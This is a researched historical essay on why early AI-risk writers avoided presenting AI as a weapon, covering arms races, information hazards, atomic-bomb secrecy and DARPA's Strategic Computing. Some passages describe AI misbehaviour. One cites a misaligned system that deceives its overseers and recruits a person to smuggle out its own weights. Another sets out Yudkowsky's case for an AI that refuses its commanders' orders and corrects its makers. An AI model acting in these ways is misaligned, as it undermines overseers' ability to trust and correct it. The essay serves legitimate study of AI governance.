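# Why early AI-risk advocates avoided presenting AI as a weapon: arms-race fears, information hazards and risk estimates

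## The question and the terms it needs

Around 2000, a small number of writers began to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction once it surpassed human intelligence. Most belonged to one of two organisations or to the mailing lists and forums around them. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. The writers in this circle from about 2000 to 2014 were the early advocates of concern about AI risk.

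Early AI-risk advocates made very large claims for the technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed machine intelligence with nuclear holocaust and nanotechnology among the things that might decide whether humankind has a future. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one, would be "the most important invention ever made". That sounds like something generals would want and terrorists might hope to use against a city, yet the early advocates wrote comparatively little about either use.

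*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a summary of the Singularity Institute's case, is mostly about a danger that involves no enemy. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", it describes an AI system with a use for energy that might harvest all the solar, chemical and nuclear energy it could reach, and people would die because they needed the same resources. Its nine short sections don't mention armies or terrorists. Rivalry over AI comes up twice, each time in part of a sentence, once as a reason why a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce and once as an AI "arms race" that might be won by whichever competitor was most willing to give up safety for speed. The emphasis went back to the Institute's beginnings, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out to design a "Friendly" AI, his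 word for one whose own motives are benevolent.

Early AI-risk advocates may have avoided presenting AI as a weapon out of discretion, fearing that such talk would set states racing to build it or give attackers the idea. They may also have thought an uncontrolled machine was the larger danger and written about what worried them most. Both could be true of the same person, which is much of what makes the question hard.

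### Misalignment, misuse and three meanings of "weapon"

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Keeping such a system in check is the control problem. Misuse means that people deliberately use a working AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, gives an example of each. A hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to its overseers' scrutiny (the paper uses "knows" in a loose sense, which it defines). The paper distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent, because bad humans and bad machines require different safeguards.

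Shah and colleagues define misuse more narrowly than everyday usage does, because they require the user to act against the developer's wishes. A defence ministry that built its own system and attacked a city with it would fall outside their definition, since it would be both developer and user. Any inquiry into military AI needs the wider sense, which covers this case. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

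Reducing one of the two dangers can also increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a general AI system that does what people want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise that risk. They think the conflict can be avoided in principle. Still, if they are right, a writer who put the control problem first was also taking a position on misuse, knowingly or not.

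"AI as a weapon" runs together at least three claims, and the early advocates did not treat them alike.

One way to present AI as a weapon is to say that armies will use it on the battlefield, to advise commanders or fire weapons. The advocates discussed this openly on SL4, a public mailing list. In a thread headed "Military applications of SI", Rogers (2001) objected that technology of that level would bring so many other changes that current military doctrine would be largely obsolete. In *Military Friendly AI*, a post to the same list, Yudkowsky (2002) reported with some discomfort that he could find nothing in his theory to rule out combat. He thought fighting would not in itself corrupt a Friendly AI. The question led him to the control problem, because he worried that commanders would want a docile tool and would cripple the system's moral development when it began to question orders.

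A second claim is that terrorists or other attackers will use AI to kill on a large scale. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave a reason to worry less about such people. He observed that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so a scenario in which someone destroys it by mistake is very worrying. This reasoning is sound for the end of the world, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who would be satisfied with killing a million people.

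The remaining claim is that the state that first builds sufficiently advanced AI will permanently dominate the others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea, under the name "decisive strategic advantage", became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. The early advocates agreed that the first such system would matter a great deal, but they doubted that its owner would benefit. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues saw the machines' values as what was at stake, so in their view a state that won the race with a misaligned system would gain nothing.

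Weapon framing presents AI mainly as a means of military power or terrorist attack. Race framing presents AI development as a contest that one state must win against another. The two often appear together, but a government can also want to win for the sake of its economy, without mentioning weapons. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people used the rhetoric of a race sometimes in a military context and sometimes more broadly, as when companies competed for scarce researchers or China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

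### Information hazards

The same circle supplied the vocabulary for the fear that talk itself might do damage. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper leaves lies and errors aside. Bostrom sorted these hazards by what passes from one person to another, and three of the types are relevant to AI.

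- In a data hazard, specific details create the risk. The code to the burglar alarm is an example.
- In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough and the listener can work out the details. A burglar who has never thought of looking under doormats for spare keys needs only the suggestion.
- In an attention hazard, the idea or the data are already "known", and pointing at them adds to the risk all the same. Every burglar has heard about doormats, but a newsletter that begs the residents of one particular street to stop hiding keys there tells him where to start.

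Bostrom argues that drawing attention to potent ways of doing harm can help an attacker. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for a good one, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens it. The better defenders identify their own greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to the other side.

Between 2000 and 2014, attention was nearly all that anyone could still withhold from AI. Nobody knew how to build human-level AI, as the Institute acknowledged in its 2010 summary, so there was no recipe to leak. The idea had been public for decades. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published the notion of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and quickly leave human intelligence behind. The military version was public too. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, a contributor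 who signed as FWP asked, apparently in September 2000, what it would mean if the world's militaries were in an AI race, and pictured machines advancing military science 24 hours a day. Only a handful of people read that post, so a discreet writer could still influence how many more people thought about the idea and how seriously.

Bostrom warned that trying to hide an idea can itself be hazardous, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Someone who accepted both points but was still nervous would probably write about something else rather than forbid the topic, and to outsiders this restraint would look like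 lack of interest.

A draft of the typology in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) circulated two years before publication, but by then the advocates had been writing for most of a decade. People can act on a worry before it has a name, so evidence of discretion in the earlier years has to come from the advocates' reasoning rather than their use of the term "information hazard".

### Two arguments for discretion, and their rival

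Discretion could rest on either of two arguments. They have different villains, and a writer might accept one and reject the other. The strategic argument is about states:

1. If prominent writers present AI as a weapon, governments become more interested in it.
2. Interested governments pay for more capable AI and hurry, for fear that a rival will get there first.
3. Money and hurry bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time and care for making it safe.
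4. Less safety means a greater chance that the first very powerful system is misaligned.
5. This added danger outweighs whatever good the warning would have done.

The infohazard argument is about attackers:

1. Public talk of AI as a means of attack brings it to the notice of people who want to do harm.
2. Some of them, who would otherwise have chosen another method or none, look into AI.
3. Some of those make attempts, and AI makes the attempts likelier to succeed or worse in effect.
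4. Defenders gain less from the talk than attackers do.

Several writers support the middle premises of the strategic argument. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that people who declare an "arms race" are usually pressing for more spending, criticising those in office or appealing for measures to reduce a perceived risk. Only the first of these supports premise 2, and the last counts against it. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger to each country was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. It dismissed fears of a robot uprising, so a person can accept premise 3 without sharing the early advocates' picture of AI. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University published essays against treating AI as a zero-sum competition. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as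 damaging* summarises the essayists' concern that the race framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

These are judgements, not measurements, and they come too late to show what anybody believed in 2005. Bostrom's 2011 paper is closer in time and contains a related argument about weapons in general. If weapons come in generations and a leading state can keep only about one generation secret, then inventing faster also makes its rivals learn faster. Its lead stays the same size, but both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. A country already far ahead in conventional arms might therefore harm itself by rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. An advocate who reasoned this way about bombs would have needed little more to apply the same reasoning to AI.

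Premise 3 of the infohazard argument was weak in the early years. A terrorist inspired by a blog post in 2005 would have found no AI system capable of much, while a government could at least have paid for research. So the strategic argument applied before any dangerous AI existed, but the infohazard argument became stronger only as working systems improved.

Either argument, if enough people accepted it, could support a discretion norm, an informal rule that members of a community weigh the harm an idea could do before discussing it in public. Such a norm is fragile because one member can make an idea public even if everyone else stays silent, a problem that Oxford philosophers later analysed as the unilateralist's curse. Their colleagues also built a mathematical model of how rivalry reduces safety.

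The rival explanation does not require a norm of discretion. It holds that the advocates wrote more about misalignment because they judged it more likely than misuse, or worse if it happened. Yudkowsky's remark that few people would choose to destroy the world fits this explanation well. But a writer who was discreet for strategic reasons would share that judgement, because premise 4 of the strategic argument, in the advocates' version, assumes that misalignment is the thing to fear. The dispute is over whether fear of an arms race or of attackers kept the advocates from saying things about weapons that they would otherwise have said.

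### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can help to settle that.

1. Reasons stated at the time. The best evidence would be an advocate who wrote, in the years in question, that he was holding back on military AI because of what states or attackers might do. Recollections from 2020 or later count for less, since by then the writers knew how things had turned out. The absence of such statements counts against discretion only weakly, because to announce that one is keeping quiet about something draws attention to it.

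2. A gap between private and public statements. If advocates discussed AI weapons at length in letters or closed meetings and left them out of their papers, something made them leave the subject out. If the private record has the same proportions as the public one, the rival explanation gains. Public list archives such as SL4's fall somewhere between the two, since anyone could read them but few did.

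3. Silence about AI weapons but not about other weapons. A writer who describes engineered germs and nanotechnological arms in detail, and passes over AI arms, is plainly not squeamish about weapons. His silence needs a reason peculiar to AI. Fear of attackers is a poor candidate, because it would apply at least as strongly to germs. Fear of a race for AI would do, and so would the belief that AI is dangerous chiefly in another way, so this test separates the two arguments for discretion better than it separates discretion from its rival.

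4. A change of emphasis once states were racing anyway. There is little point in shielding governments from an idea that they have already adopted. If discretion had been holding the advocates back, they should have begun to speak freely about military AI when the race was under way, even if their estimates of the risks had not moved. The difficulty is that AI systems became far more useful to soldiers and criminals over the same years, which gave an advocate who had never held anything back a good reason to start writing about misuse too.

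## Earlier cases in which warnings, or silence, alerted governments and terrorists, 1939–1999

Physicists argued about whether to keep dangerous ideas quiet sixty years before AI-risk writers did. In 1939 a few of them saw that their results might lead to an atomic bomb, and had to decide whether to publish and whether to tell a government. They tried both silence and warning, and historians can compare what followed because all five major powers tried to develop a bomb during the same war. Later in the century, the American military promoted AI to Congress as a tool of war, and an al-Qaeda leader wrote about how his group came to consider biological weapons.

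### Szilárd and the fission papers

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking an atom released more than one new neutron, and each of those struck another atom, the reaction would multiply and might power a bomb. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and gave the patent to the Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

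Historians disagree about why Szilárd patented the idea. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats the patent as the only means a scientist then had of restricting how others used his work. In an April 2014 conversation with Grace, published as *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein said he thinks Szilárd wanted security officials and technical experts to examine the idea and then pay for research on it. If so, Szilárd, who is best remembered for nuclear secrecy, began by trying to interest the military. The military was not interested. Nobody in 1934 knew of a reaction that would do what the patent required, and Wellerstein thinks people who took Szilárd for something of a crank may have been right on the evidence they had.

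That changed in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Szilárd, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

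On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. He said that fission might lead to bombs and that he would cable if the Americans agreed to keep quiet. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

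German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and Szilárd's side gained support. Fermi gave way to the majority at Columbia and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of the month Szilárd and Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

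Joliot refused. Weart gives several reasons, most of them ordinary. Joliot believed in open science. He expected somebody else to publish first, which would have deprived his group of credit and research money. He thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs, and he doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. An American press release also wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with his group's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already.

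His group's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but a chain reaction looks possible with either number. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences as well.

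The case of the French paper is strong evidence that a publication can lead states to start work on a weapon. It is weaker evidence against presenting a technology as a weapon, because the paper reported a measurement, and the readers who raised the alarm were scientists who could see for themselves what it meant. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was closer to a data hazard than to an attention hazard. The case also shows that one laboratory's refusal can break a norm of discretion, even when nearly everyone else has agreed to it.

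Szilárd had more success in 1940. The American government would not impose censorship, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, so Szilárd approached his colleagues one by one. He held back a long paper on reactors. Fermi lost his temper but agreed, at the request of a senior Columbia colleague, to keep quiet about how well graphite worked in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that pointed to what physicists later named plutonium, the easier material for a bomb. In June, after two Berkeley physicists had published a closely related result without seeing its significance, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of scientists read papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. According to the Department of Energy's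 *Early Uranium Research*, Vannevar Bush, who took charge of defence research in June, also blocked further articles on uranium.

It is harder to say how much the secrecy achieved. Weart suggests that the graphite result might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans apparently didn't notice. By his dates, German scientists also worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after Szilárd persuaded Turner to wait.

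MIRI took an interest in this history because people had cited Szilárd as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the danger. In 2015 it published a study by Katja Grace, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, that checked this story. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them. Grace concluded that Szilárd made several good predictions, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

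### The letter to Roosevelt and the report from Britain

While Szilárd was trying to keep physicists quiet, he also helped to draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter said that uranium research made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable, that Germany was probably supporting such work and that the United States should do the same. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who knew Roosevelt, took it to him on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day. Roosevelt then set up a committee on uranium.

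The early spending doesn't fit the common story that the letter's warning started the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. If that story were true, it would give a worried scientist a very good reason to say nothing to a president. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee's first report led to $6,000 of spending in February 1940, about three dollars for every million that the American programme had spent by the end of the war. Ord puts total spending up to the autumn of 1942 at $15 million, and spending over the following three years at more than a hundred times as much.

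Scientists had already approached the government before the letter. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Columbia's George Pegram telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for its representatives to meet Fermi. The Navy expressed interest and asked to hear more, but offered no money.

British research persuaded the Americans to act. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need pounds of the right kind of uranium, not the tons others had supposed. In a secret memorandum to the government, they argued that if Germany had this weapon or would soon have it, no shelter would help. The most effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb, so Britain should start at once. The government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb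 was feasible and sent its findings to the United States. The head of the American uranium committee filed the report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had answered, and he convinced several influential scientists. On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. A year later the Army was in charge of the American bomb project.

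Wellerstein told Grace that without Einstein's letter the bomb would have arrived at about the same time. He thought another part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have formed a similar committee. He called this speculative and allowed that the committee that followed the letter may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Ord is more generous to Szilárd, crediting him with the largest part in getting the American government involved at all, but he agrees that its commitment was quite limited. Grace likewise found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

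So the letter is a poor example of a warning that starts an arms race. The MAUD report is a better one, since it too came from scientists who feared that an enemy would build a bomb first, and it did lead to the Manhattan Project. Unlike the letter, it contained plans for producing a bomb, and the Department of Energy attributes its influence to those plans and to the standing of the scientists who drew them up. The report also made the bomb look affordable. It estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for this type of bomb cost more than forty times that.

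Ord argues that the feasibility of an atomic bomb was itself among the most important secrets of the war. A government that spends too little on a new weapon gets nothing for its money, so it hesitates until someone can assure it that the weapon will work. A writer in 2005 who described superintelligence as a weapon could not have given a government a design or a cost estimate, so the warning would have resembled Szilárd's patent more than the MAUD report. The analogy is imperfect, because the argument for discretion about AI requires only that talk make governments more interested, and the Einstein–Szilárd letter did lead to funding for graphite and uranium for early experiments. But the atomic case suggests that a warning with no engineering behind it has little effect on what a state spends.

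### Racing a rival that had stopped

The same history gives much better support to another part of the strategic argument, that governments hurry when they fear a rival. Fear of a German bomb drove the scientists who joined the British and American programmes. Frisch later said he kept pursuing the idea because it was fairly obvious and some German had very probably had it too. He was right about the Germans, whose war office had a secret nuclear project by the spring of 1939, months before Roosevelt saw Einstein's letter.

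In June 1942, however, Germany's leaders decided against an all-out effort, which they did not expect to produce a bomb in time to affect the war. The American programme got its large budget and top priority that autumn, so it spent nearly all its money on a race that Germany had already left. The Allies found this out late: according to Wellerstein, it was in November 1944 that Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of the mission sent to investigate, judged that the German programme appeared stillborn. One reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* argues that the Americans could be confident only once they had access to German scientists. Joseph Rotblat left the project after hearing that there was no German bomb to deter, and hardly anyone followed him. Einstein said after the war that had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

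On a harsh view, the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, to meet a threat that did not exist, and Soviet spies then carried the results to Moscow. International control might have been more likely if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. The lesson for anyone who fears an AI race would be to make very sure that a rival is racing before joining in, and to distrust secrecy, since it can prevent a mistaken belief from being corrected.

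Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew. The Germans spent more on their V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project, so they could have afforded a bomb, and it was very important to prevent Hitler from being the only one to have it. But he accepts that signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly, which raised the risk the Americans were trying to reduce. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German side, also attributed his government's new interest in nuclear physics to worry about an American bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. This is weak evidence because it is one participant's recollection, but it supports the same point.

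The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In November 1957 a government panel reported that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, and intelligence estimates soon predicted that it would have hundreds. The United States rushed to catch up. By the autumn of 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. Like the MAUD scientists, and unlike the early AI-risk advocates, the people who raised the alarm were trusted experts with access to secrets.

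These cases support the strategic argument's claim that fear of a rival brings money and haste, but they don't establish that outsiders' warnings create that fear. In 1939 it came mostly from the war, and Ord lists the absence of a looming world war among the ways AI may turn out differently. The American proposals of the 2020s for an AI "Manhattan Project" are named after a programme founded on a belief about its rival that was out of date before the work had properly begun.

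### What silence gave away

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he looked through recent foreign physics journals. He found nothing in the American, British or German ones about fission, which had filled journals three years earlier, and concluded that the scientists were working on a weapon. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in the magazine *Physics Today*, describes what he noticed. In April he wrote to Stalin and, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, urged him to resume nuclear research and start building a bomb.

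Flyorov's 1942 letter was probably not a very important cause of the Kremlin's interest. Soviet intelligence had already learned of the British and American work. John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to intelligence reports of this kind, and Scientific Russia links Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943 to intelligence that confirmed what he had guessed. Ord dates the Soviet inference from missing names to 1940, two years before Flyorov's letter. Somebody else may have noticed earlier, or one of the dates may be wrong.

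Open publication had alerted Soviet scientists too. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar to urge military work on atomic energy. He based his case on recent research papers, most of them foreign (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Within about a year of this letter, another Soviet physicist also argued for a bomb, and his evidence was that other countries had stopped publishing such research.

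The Smyth Report shows more precisely how withholding information can reveal its importance. The American government released this official account of the project in August 1945, partly to separate what scientists could discuss from what they had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about a technical problem in reactors that the censors had meant to leave out, and they removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and concluded from the omission that the problem was important. Bostrom's warning about attempts to hide an idea, which he illustrated with *Spycatcher*, applies to this case.

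In both episodes, the silence was noticeable because it followed discussion. A writer who discusses AI weapons freely for years and then stops leaves a similar gap, as does a community that removes posts, but a writer who has never discussed them does not. This gives someone worried about alerting governments a reason to be discreet from the start or not at all.

Ord draws a different lesson for AI from Soviet espionage. Ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. A team that planned to build powerful AI first and work on safety just before the end would therefore have rivals close behind it and almost no time for the safety work. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest. His argument also implies that discretion has limited value, since even very strict secrecy delayed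 a determined rival only briefly.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The closest precedent for military arguments leading to funding for AI capabilities was Strategic Computing, a programme that involved no secrecy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American armed forces, launched it in 1983. Japan had recently announced its Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers that could reason, and DARPA told Congress that the United States needed to keep its lead.

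DARPA promised three applications, one for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself across country, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" (software to advise a fighter pilot in combat), and the Navy a system to help the commanders of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had wanted to build a broad base of chips, computer designs and AI software and let uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, pressed for the applications because he believed Congress would pay for them. They planned to spend about $600 million over five years, and by 1993 the programme had spent about $1 billion.

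DARPA's Strategic Computing program did not produce machine intelligence. The Army's vehicle followed roads at a test site near Denver but never became a usable scout, and the pilot's associate did not go into service. The Navy did get some planning software that its Pacific Fleet could use. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back AI and shifted its focus to faster computers. Japan's Fifth Generation project also fell well short of its aims and ended in 1992, so it had been a weaker rival than the case for the American program implied.

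Here the weapon and race framings together brought AI a great deal of money, as the strategic argument predicts. The argument also predicts that such money will bring powerful AI sooner, but it did not do so in any obvious way, because nobody yet knew how to build it. The programme did support early self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, which continued for decades. An advocate in 2000 could therefore have read the episode as reassurance that military money is mostly wasted, or as a warning about what the same money would do once the science was ready.

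Unlike the early AI-risk advocates, DARPA's managers wanted funds and chose their language to get them. Computer scientists who opposed the programme, including members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, warned in public that AI would be unreliable in battle. They neither started the programme nor stopped it. The case shows that calling AI a weapon helps somebody who is asking for a budget, but it provides much less evidence about whether a critic who calls AI a weapon accidentally adds to that budget.

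### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

The most quoted evidence for the infohazard argument about attackers is a single memo. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the most senior figures around Osama bin Laden, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Mohammed Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. He remarked that the group had become aware of them only because the enemy kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell.

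This nearly matches Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard. Biological weapons had been notorious for decades, and Zawahiri credits Western officials with making the subject look worth his time, not with teaching him anything technical. Attackers rarely explain in private documents where their ideas came from, and it is even less common for the explanation to match the theory so closely.

Still, the memo is one man's account, and Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague, so he had a reason to stress the enemy's fear of such weapons. Bin Laden had already said publicly in 1998 that acquiring unconventional weapons was a religious duty, so it is doubtful that the subject was as new to the group as Zawahiri suggested. Al-Qaeda began a small biological effort in Afghanistan, but no evidence has emerged that it had a working weapon when the American invasion ended the work in 2001. The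 memo supports the claim that public alarm can direct an attacker's attention, but not the claim that the resulting attempt will succeed. If the alarm led al-Qaeda to underestimate the difficulty, it may even have caused the group to waste some of its effort.

Biosecurity researchers have not concluded from such cases that people should stay silent. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that anyone with hazardous information should consider how much it would help good and bad actors, then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Defenders need some warnings, but a general statement that an attack would be easy may help attackers more than defenders.

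The newspaper reported on the Kabul computer at the end of 2001, so the memo cannot explain why anyone writing about AI in 2000 or for most of 2001 left terrorists out. After that, a writer who followed the news could have known that a terrorist group had said its enemies' warnings gave it the idea.

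## What the first AI-risk writers said about military AI, 2000–2008

About two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians list, wrote that he had thought of a cheap way for terrorists to do enormous damage. He asked whether posting it would alert the defenders or give terrorists an idea they had missed. Yudkowsky thought there was very little risk of telling terrorists anything new, but he still advised Jones not to post the idea and to send it privately to one friend with military connections. He made an exception for dangers that ordinary people could take precautions against, which could be posted. He also said he regretted having once posted, "for no better reason than to win an argument", an easy way for "red goo" (self-replicating machines built to destroy) to make fusion weapons.

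This exchange is good evidence that at least one early advocate practised discretion a decade before Bostrom published his paper on information hazards. But it concerned methods of attack, and neither of the two ideas was about AI. Nine months later the same man wrote at length on another public list about sending AI into combat.

### Soldiers and secret agencies on the mailing lists

Members of these lists speculated freely about military AI. In October 2000, a contributor to Extropians who signed as J. R. suggested that a secret American agency might already have AI close to the human level. He thought whoever got there first would keep it secret and use the system to breed a better one. The idea that a military race could hasten a machine takeover was older than the lists. In a timeline of ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) traced it to *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones.

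The SL4 thread of March 2001 was more practical. Jimmy Wales, apparently the co-founder of Wikipedia, argued that computers a thousand or a million times more powerful for the same money were bound to matter to armies. He imagined a machine gun that timed its own shots to hit enemies and miss friends while a soldier sprayed bullets.

Rogers thought the idea wouldn't work. He wrote that the most advanced American targeting systems then in testing ran on old, slow chips because those chips were already fast enough. Weapons designers were struggling instead with the strength and heat resistance of materials. Soldiers couldn't always tell friend from enemy at arm's length, let alone at a thousand metres, because an enemy might wear their uniform, or hide his gun and pass for a civilian. Rogers expected machines to go on evaluating sensor data and advising commanders while humans pulled the trigger.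 He added that no soldier was going to carry a .50-calibre machine gun alone. Nothing in his reply suggests that Wales should have kept the idea to himself.

### The argument of "Military Friendly AI"

By 2002 the question was practical for at least one member of the SL4 mailing list. Stephen Reed (2002) worked for Cycorp, a company trying to build AI on a large store of common-sense knowledge. In May he told the list about Cycorp's work on two DARPA projects. In a post of 27 June, "Military Friendly AI", Yudkowsky conceded that Reed was right on one point.

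Yudkowsky would have liked to call military work on Friendly AI too dangerous, but his theory gave him no grounds to. *Creating Friendly AI* had already proposed a design in which a young AI treats what its programmers tell it about right and wrong as evidence, which it can later examine and correct. So it matters more that the programmers are honest than that they are right. If a researcher sincerely believes a war is just and asks the AI to advise a commander or control a weapon, the AI may acquire a false belief, but it can still discover the error. Yudkowsky wrote that it should say "Oops" and get over it when it grows up.

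Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which the researcher tells the AI that the war is unjust but that it should fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because once grown it will save more lives than it took. Only a very alien mind could go along with that and suffer no moral after-effects, and he thought an AI would be alien enough to do so.

He did see a danger if the AI refused to fight. If the Singularity Institute sold a small AI for placing advertisements and a customer complained that it would not advertise cigarettes, he wrote, the staff would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because the system had begun to correct its makers' moral reasoning. He thought a military project would probably regard the same behaviour as a fault. Its staff would first try to argue the AI out of its objection, and their rationalisations could damage the parts of the system that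 repair moral mistakes. If the AI still refused, they might alter it directly, which he was sure would break its development.

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could be a soldier of conscience but not a weapon. He suspected that if two opposing armies used copies of the same combat AI, and the copies could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. As an outsider, he didn't know whether anyone could write that possibility into a DARPA grant or explain it to a general. If someone familiar with the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to use weapons funding to build a seed AI, one designed to improve itself.

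The argument is more careful than its conclusion sounds, but it depends on a design that nobody had built. Less than a year later, Yudkowsky called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete", so it is hard to see how the theory could already have settled what combat would do to a mind. The harder case also resembles the danger, because the researcher who tells the AI to fight an unjust war also tells it not to second-guess his ethics, which is close to what the commanders do when they override a refusal. Yudkowsky could answer that the researcher, unlike the commanders, is candid. But the project's safety would then depend on an army being more honest with the AI than armies usually are with their troops.

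He also held that the same thing could happen in a company, or anywhere else that developers answered to somebody who cared more about another goal. Yudkowsky had similarly remarked in *Creating Friendly AI* that a business would not want its data-mining system arguing with the chief executive about layoffs. Military officers would probably have a much stronger motive to make the system docile, because an army may lose a battle if its weapons stop firing, while an advertiser can take a refund.

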